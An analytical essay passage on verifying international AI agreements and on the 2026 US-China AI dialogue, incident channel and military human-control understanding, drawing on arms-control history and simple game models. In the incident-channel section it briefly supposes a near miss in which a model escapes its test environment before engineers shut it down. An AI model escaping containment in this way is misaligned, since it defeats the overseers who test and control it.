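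They calculate that inspectors who thoroughly test one chip in every thousand have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. That would deter cheating for a prize of 5 in the earlier example, but not for a prize of 20. If a state compromises only one chip, inspectors have a 0.1% chance of finding it, and one chip may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

### Can rivals build the tools together?

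In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that tools for verifying AI agreements are less sensitive than powerful models, so governments could develop them with other countries. The Joint Verification Experiment somewhat supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union compared instruments without having to share bomb designs.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a more cautious conclusion in 2024. He studied when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that rivals need a high degree of trust to share complex technologies, because their experts have to work closely together and each side may expose sensitive information. Simple ideas are easier to share without much contact.

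AI verification tools could fall on either side of this line. Governments could probably agree on how to count chips without revealing much, but designing a secure processor together would show each side how the other protects its hardware. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also warns that helping China make its AI safer could make it more capable. It suggests that the two countries might more safely discuss incident reporting or risk management, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. If so, rivals may need some trust before they can build verification tools.

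### Where the circle returns

Satellite photographs can show a new silo without settling whether it breaks an agreement. SALT banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discusses an allegation that the Soviet Union broke this ban by building new silos. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control. Both sides had the photographs, but they still needed a shared definition of a launcher and a place to discuss the dispute.

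Agreeing on a limit to verify requires much less than shared values. Two governments can agree to limit nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without believing that a larger test is immoral. For AI, though, a limit on training runs may be hard even to define, because governments would have to decide whether many small runs that build on each other count as one large run.

Governments also have to consent to any verification more intrusive than a satellite. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The comprehensive test ban treaty provides for short-notice inspections, but nobody can order one until it enters into force (Arms Control Association, 2025). The Soviet Union accepted foreign observers at some nuclear explosions as early as 1976, once it wanted an agreement that would let it keep using such explosions for engineering projects.

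Finally, catching a cheat does little good if nobody responds. A state can resume its own arms programme without anyone's permission, which is why SALT could work without a strong shared institution. Sanctions usually need several governments to act together, and better evidence of cheating does not remove the temptation for each to leave enforcement to the others, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

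### How much trust is left?

The assurance game from the 1946 talks allows a rough estimate. Its payoffs are 3 for joint disarmament, 2 for cheating, 1 if neither side disarms and −10 for being cheated. Suppose each side has a chance *v* of catching a cheat in time. A caught cheat gets 1, and the victim, having lost some time, gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will disarm, disarming is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *v*)(1 − *p*), and cheating is worth 1 + *p*(1 − *v*).

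| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 99% | 36% |
| 100% | 33% |

Good verification therefore greatly reduces how much trust a state needs. With a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time, a state can disarm even if it thinks its rival is almost as likely to cheat as to comply. But it needs some trust even when detection is certain, because the victim of cheating loses something before it can respond.

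Verification reduces the need for trust much less if the warning comes late. If the victim's payoff after catching the cheat is −5 instead of 0, it needs to be 75% confident in its rival even when detection is certain. A state that saw new missile silos under construction usually had months or years to respond. If a rival copies a powerful AI model out of a monitored data centre, inspectors may discover the theft the next day, but they cannot take the copy back.

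## Which is coming first for advanced AI?

The United States and China are the closest real match for the two racing governments in the earlier examples. In the autumn of 2026 they opened a dialogue on the risks of advanced AI, so observers can now see what rivals choose to do first. Researchers had already proposed several orders for these steps.

### Norms first, a treaty first, or one step at a time

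Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wants to start with norms. According to Chesterman's summary of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas draws on past cases in which groups of experts changed how governments saw a new technology. The experts' ideas became global norms, and states later built cooperation and institutions on them. For AI, this would mean letting "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" settle the norms, even if the result is a patchwork.

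Chesterman objects that this takes time the world may not have. The missile defence experts Emanuel Adler studied took more than ten years to turn an idea into a treaty. Chesterman also complains that Maas writes "we" more than 400 times without explaining who has the power to act. States can cut off a rival's supply of chips, but a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A norm that governments share may never influence the people who make these decisions.

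Small groups can also leave out the state whose restraint matters most. By a United Nations count in 2024, only the members of the G7, which does not include China, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and about a hundred states had joined none. Chesterman accepts that voluntary norms can be a good start. Human rights norms grew partly because governments began with undemanding commitments that many states could join. But that example supports wide participation rather than small, like-minded groups.

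*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes beginning with a treaty. Developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits of the model, their information security and their management. An international network of government safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

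Governments would first have to agree on a threshold for the computation used in training. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. One proposal would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵, only a quarter more than GPT-4 used. This would be a very deep treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the leading companies would have to give up the models they are competing to build.

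The threshold would also need frequent revision. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model to a sixth every year, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ next year. Under one proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to adjust the threshold, and some researchers favor adjusting it every couple of months.

Inspectors would also need a rule for doubtful cases, because tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe. Some researchers look for tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to stop. Others want developers to prove that a model is safe. Suppose inspectors examine ten models and find two clearly dangerous, three clearly safe and five unclear. They would stop two models under the first approach and seven under the second. So even a plan that starts with an institution needs a norm about who bears the risk of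 a mistake.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes smaller steps. Governments would start with domestic rules requiring companies to give notice of their largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report on big data centres and share safety tests. The government safety institutes could then grow into an International AI Agency that monitored these national rules. A later agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. This follows the sequence used for nuclear technology, where the inspectorate was set up eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

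Access to chips would give countries a selfish reason to join. Belfield points out that many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But this incentive is weak for a rival building its own chips. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence, though he thought China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

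Many Chinese experts also see the chip controls as an obstacle to cooperation. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group, argues that export controls reflect a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations. Belfield's incentive could therefore drive away China, the country whose cooperation the United States most needs.

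Some early steps have also weakened. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes after a 2023 summit on AI safety, but both had renamed them by 2025. The 2025 summit also replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. By mid-2026, according to Chesterman, cybersecurity worries had led the American government to examine frontier models before release, but companies took part voluntarily.

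### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November.

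Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to a White House announcement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They may not mean the same thing by it. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that China says it wants specialised systems for industry and daily life rather than an all-powerful superintelligence, while Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins".

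Trump did not offer to slow down or share the American lead. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. On 16 November, his government tightened its chip controls by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries and requiring more licences for sales to five countries from which chips might reach China.

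In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific military limits. The report adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

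The two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The planned subjects included safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the incident channel. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it produced.

### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, began much earlier. Experts formed a committee on robot arms control around 2009, a United Nations investigator called for a moratorium in 2013, and the members of a treaty on conventional weapons took up the subject in 2014. Chesterman writes that arguments over definitions then held up progress, and that states better at deploying such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even voluntary limits.

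On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. They gave experts two years to produce a text but did not settle whether it would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported that month. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

This is a fairly direct test of Maas's order, and it supports Chesterman's complaint about time. About seventeen years passed between the experts' first committee and the decision to start drafting. Meanwhile, Ukraine used such weapons against Russia, and many governments quietly tolerated this because they sympathised with its cause, which suggests that any norm against these weapons is weak.

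### Norms, institutions or changed interests?

| Event | What kind of change it is | What would show that it leads to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | The start of an institution, which makes no rules yet | The two sides agree on tests before release, and a company delays a model because of them |
| Incident channel | A planned institution | One government reports a failure in its own model that the other could not have discovered |
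| Human control of major military action | A norm that leaders have stated but not defined | A military gives up a faster system in order to keep a human in charge |
| Drafting of rules on autonomous weapons | A formal procedure for turning a norm into rules | States that already use these weapons accept limits on them |
| American chip rule of 16 November | Pressure on a rival, with no change of interest | The United States offers to relax the rule in return for limits that both sides can check |

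The incident channel will be a weak institution until the two sides agree on what they must report. The World Internet Conference cites a count of more than 7,900 AI incidents worldwide in 2024. If each had triggered an alert, officials would have received about 22 a day and soon ignored them. If governments report only disasters, the warning may come too late. The best threshold probably lies among near misses, such as a model that escaped its test environment before engineers shut it down. But a government that reports such a failure also reveals something about its most advanced systems to its rival.

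A government also cannot warn anyone about an incident it has not heard of. If companies tell their government about 60% of serious incidents, and the government passes on half of those, its rival will learn of only 30%. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, as Belfield's order would suggest. Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would also apply to the companies whose power Chesterman thinks Maas neglects.

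The understanding on military AI is broader than the one from 2024, but it may require less than it appears to. If a commander approved an operation and software then picked 500 targets, the operation would satisfy Bessent's wording even if nobody checked the targets, because a human was involved in launching it. An officer who had to approve all 500 within two hours would have about 14 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

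Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether either military was complying, because satellites can't show whether an officer considered a decision or just pressed a button. Still, neither president wants a machine to start a war without his approval, so both have a selfish reason to observe at least the narrowest version.

### Does rivalry leave room for more?

In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard told the Los Angeles Times that she doubted China would want a discussion that drew attention to its spying or endangered its supply networks.

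The events of November support their pessimism. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, and neither side is known to have given up any AI system or capability. A government that intends to win the race has as much reason to want an incident channel as one that hopes to end it, because both want to avoid an accidental war. The superpowers kept building more weapons after they set up their Cold War communications link.

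Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning behind such a race before rejecting it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI agents that match the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing believe that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else. In the paper's model of this view, a state gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an incident channel does not change the payoffs.

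Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous to the winner than its supporters admit, that AGI might not bring domination, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. To add the danger to the model, suppose that a race by either state or both exposes each to a possible disaster that lowers its payoff by *x*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *x*, racing together 2 − *x*, and holding back alone −*x*. If *x* is below 1, each state should still race whatever the other does. If *x* is above 1, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than 2/(*x* + 1). This threshold is about 67% when *x* is 2, and 33% when *x* is 5.

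Greater fear of a disaster therefore reduces how much confidence each state needs that its rival will hold back, but each still needs some, because a state that holds back alone is still exposed to a disaster its rival causes. Both governments would also have to believe the danger is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. This is plausible, but officials who think a small lead will be decisive may not want to try.

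Public evidence about what the American government wants is mixed. Fox News reported in November that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The same week, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. These statements are compatible if he wants each country to make its own rules. That approach would allow the first part of Belfield's plan but not the international agency.

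The slow start since September is weaker evidence for the pessimists. Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November. At the same pace, the AI incident channel would start work around the end of March 2027. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, says the two sides may prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust.

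The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, as China's Commerce Ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives it experienced negotiators and regular contact, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt it. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the two governments keep talking about AI, that would be better evidence that both see a danger they want to manage together than the friendly statements in Shenzhen were.
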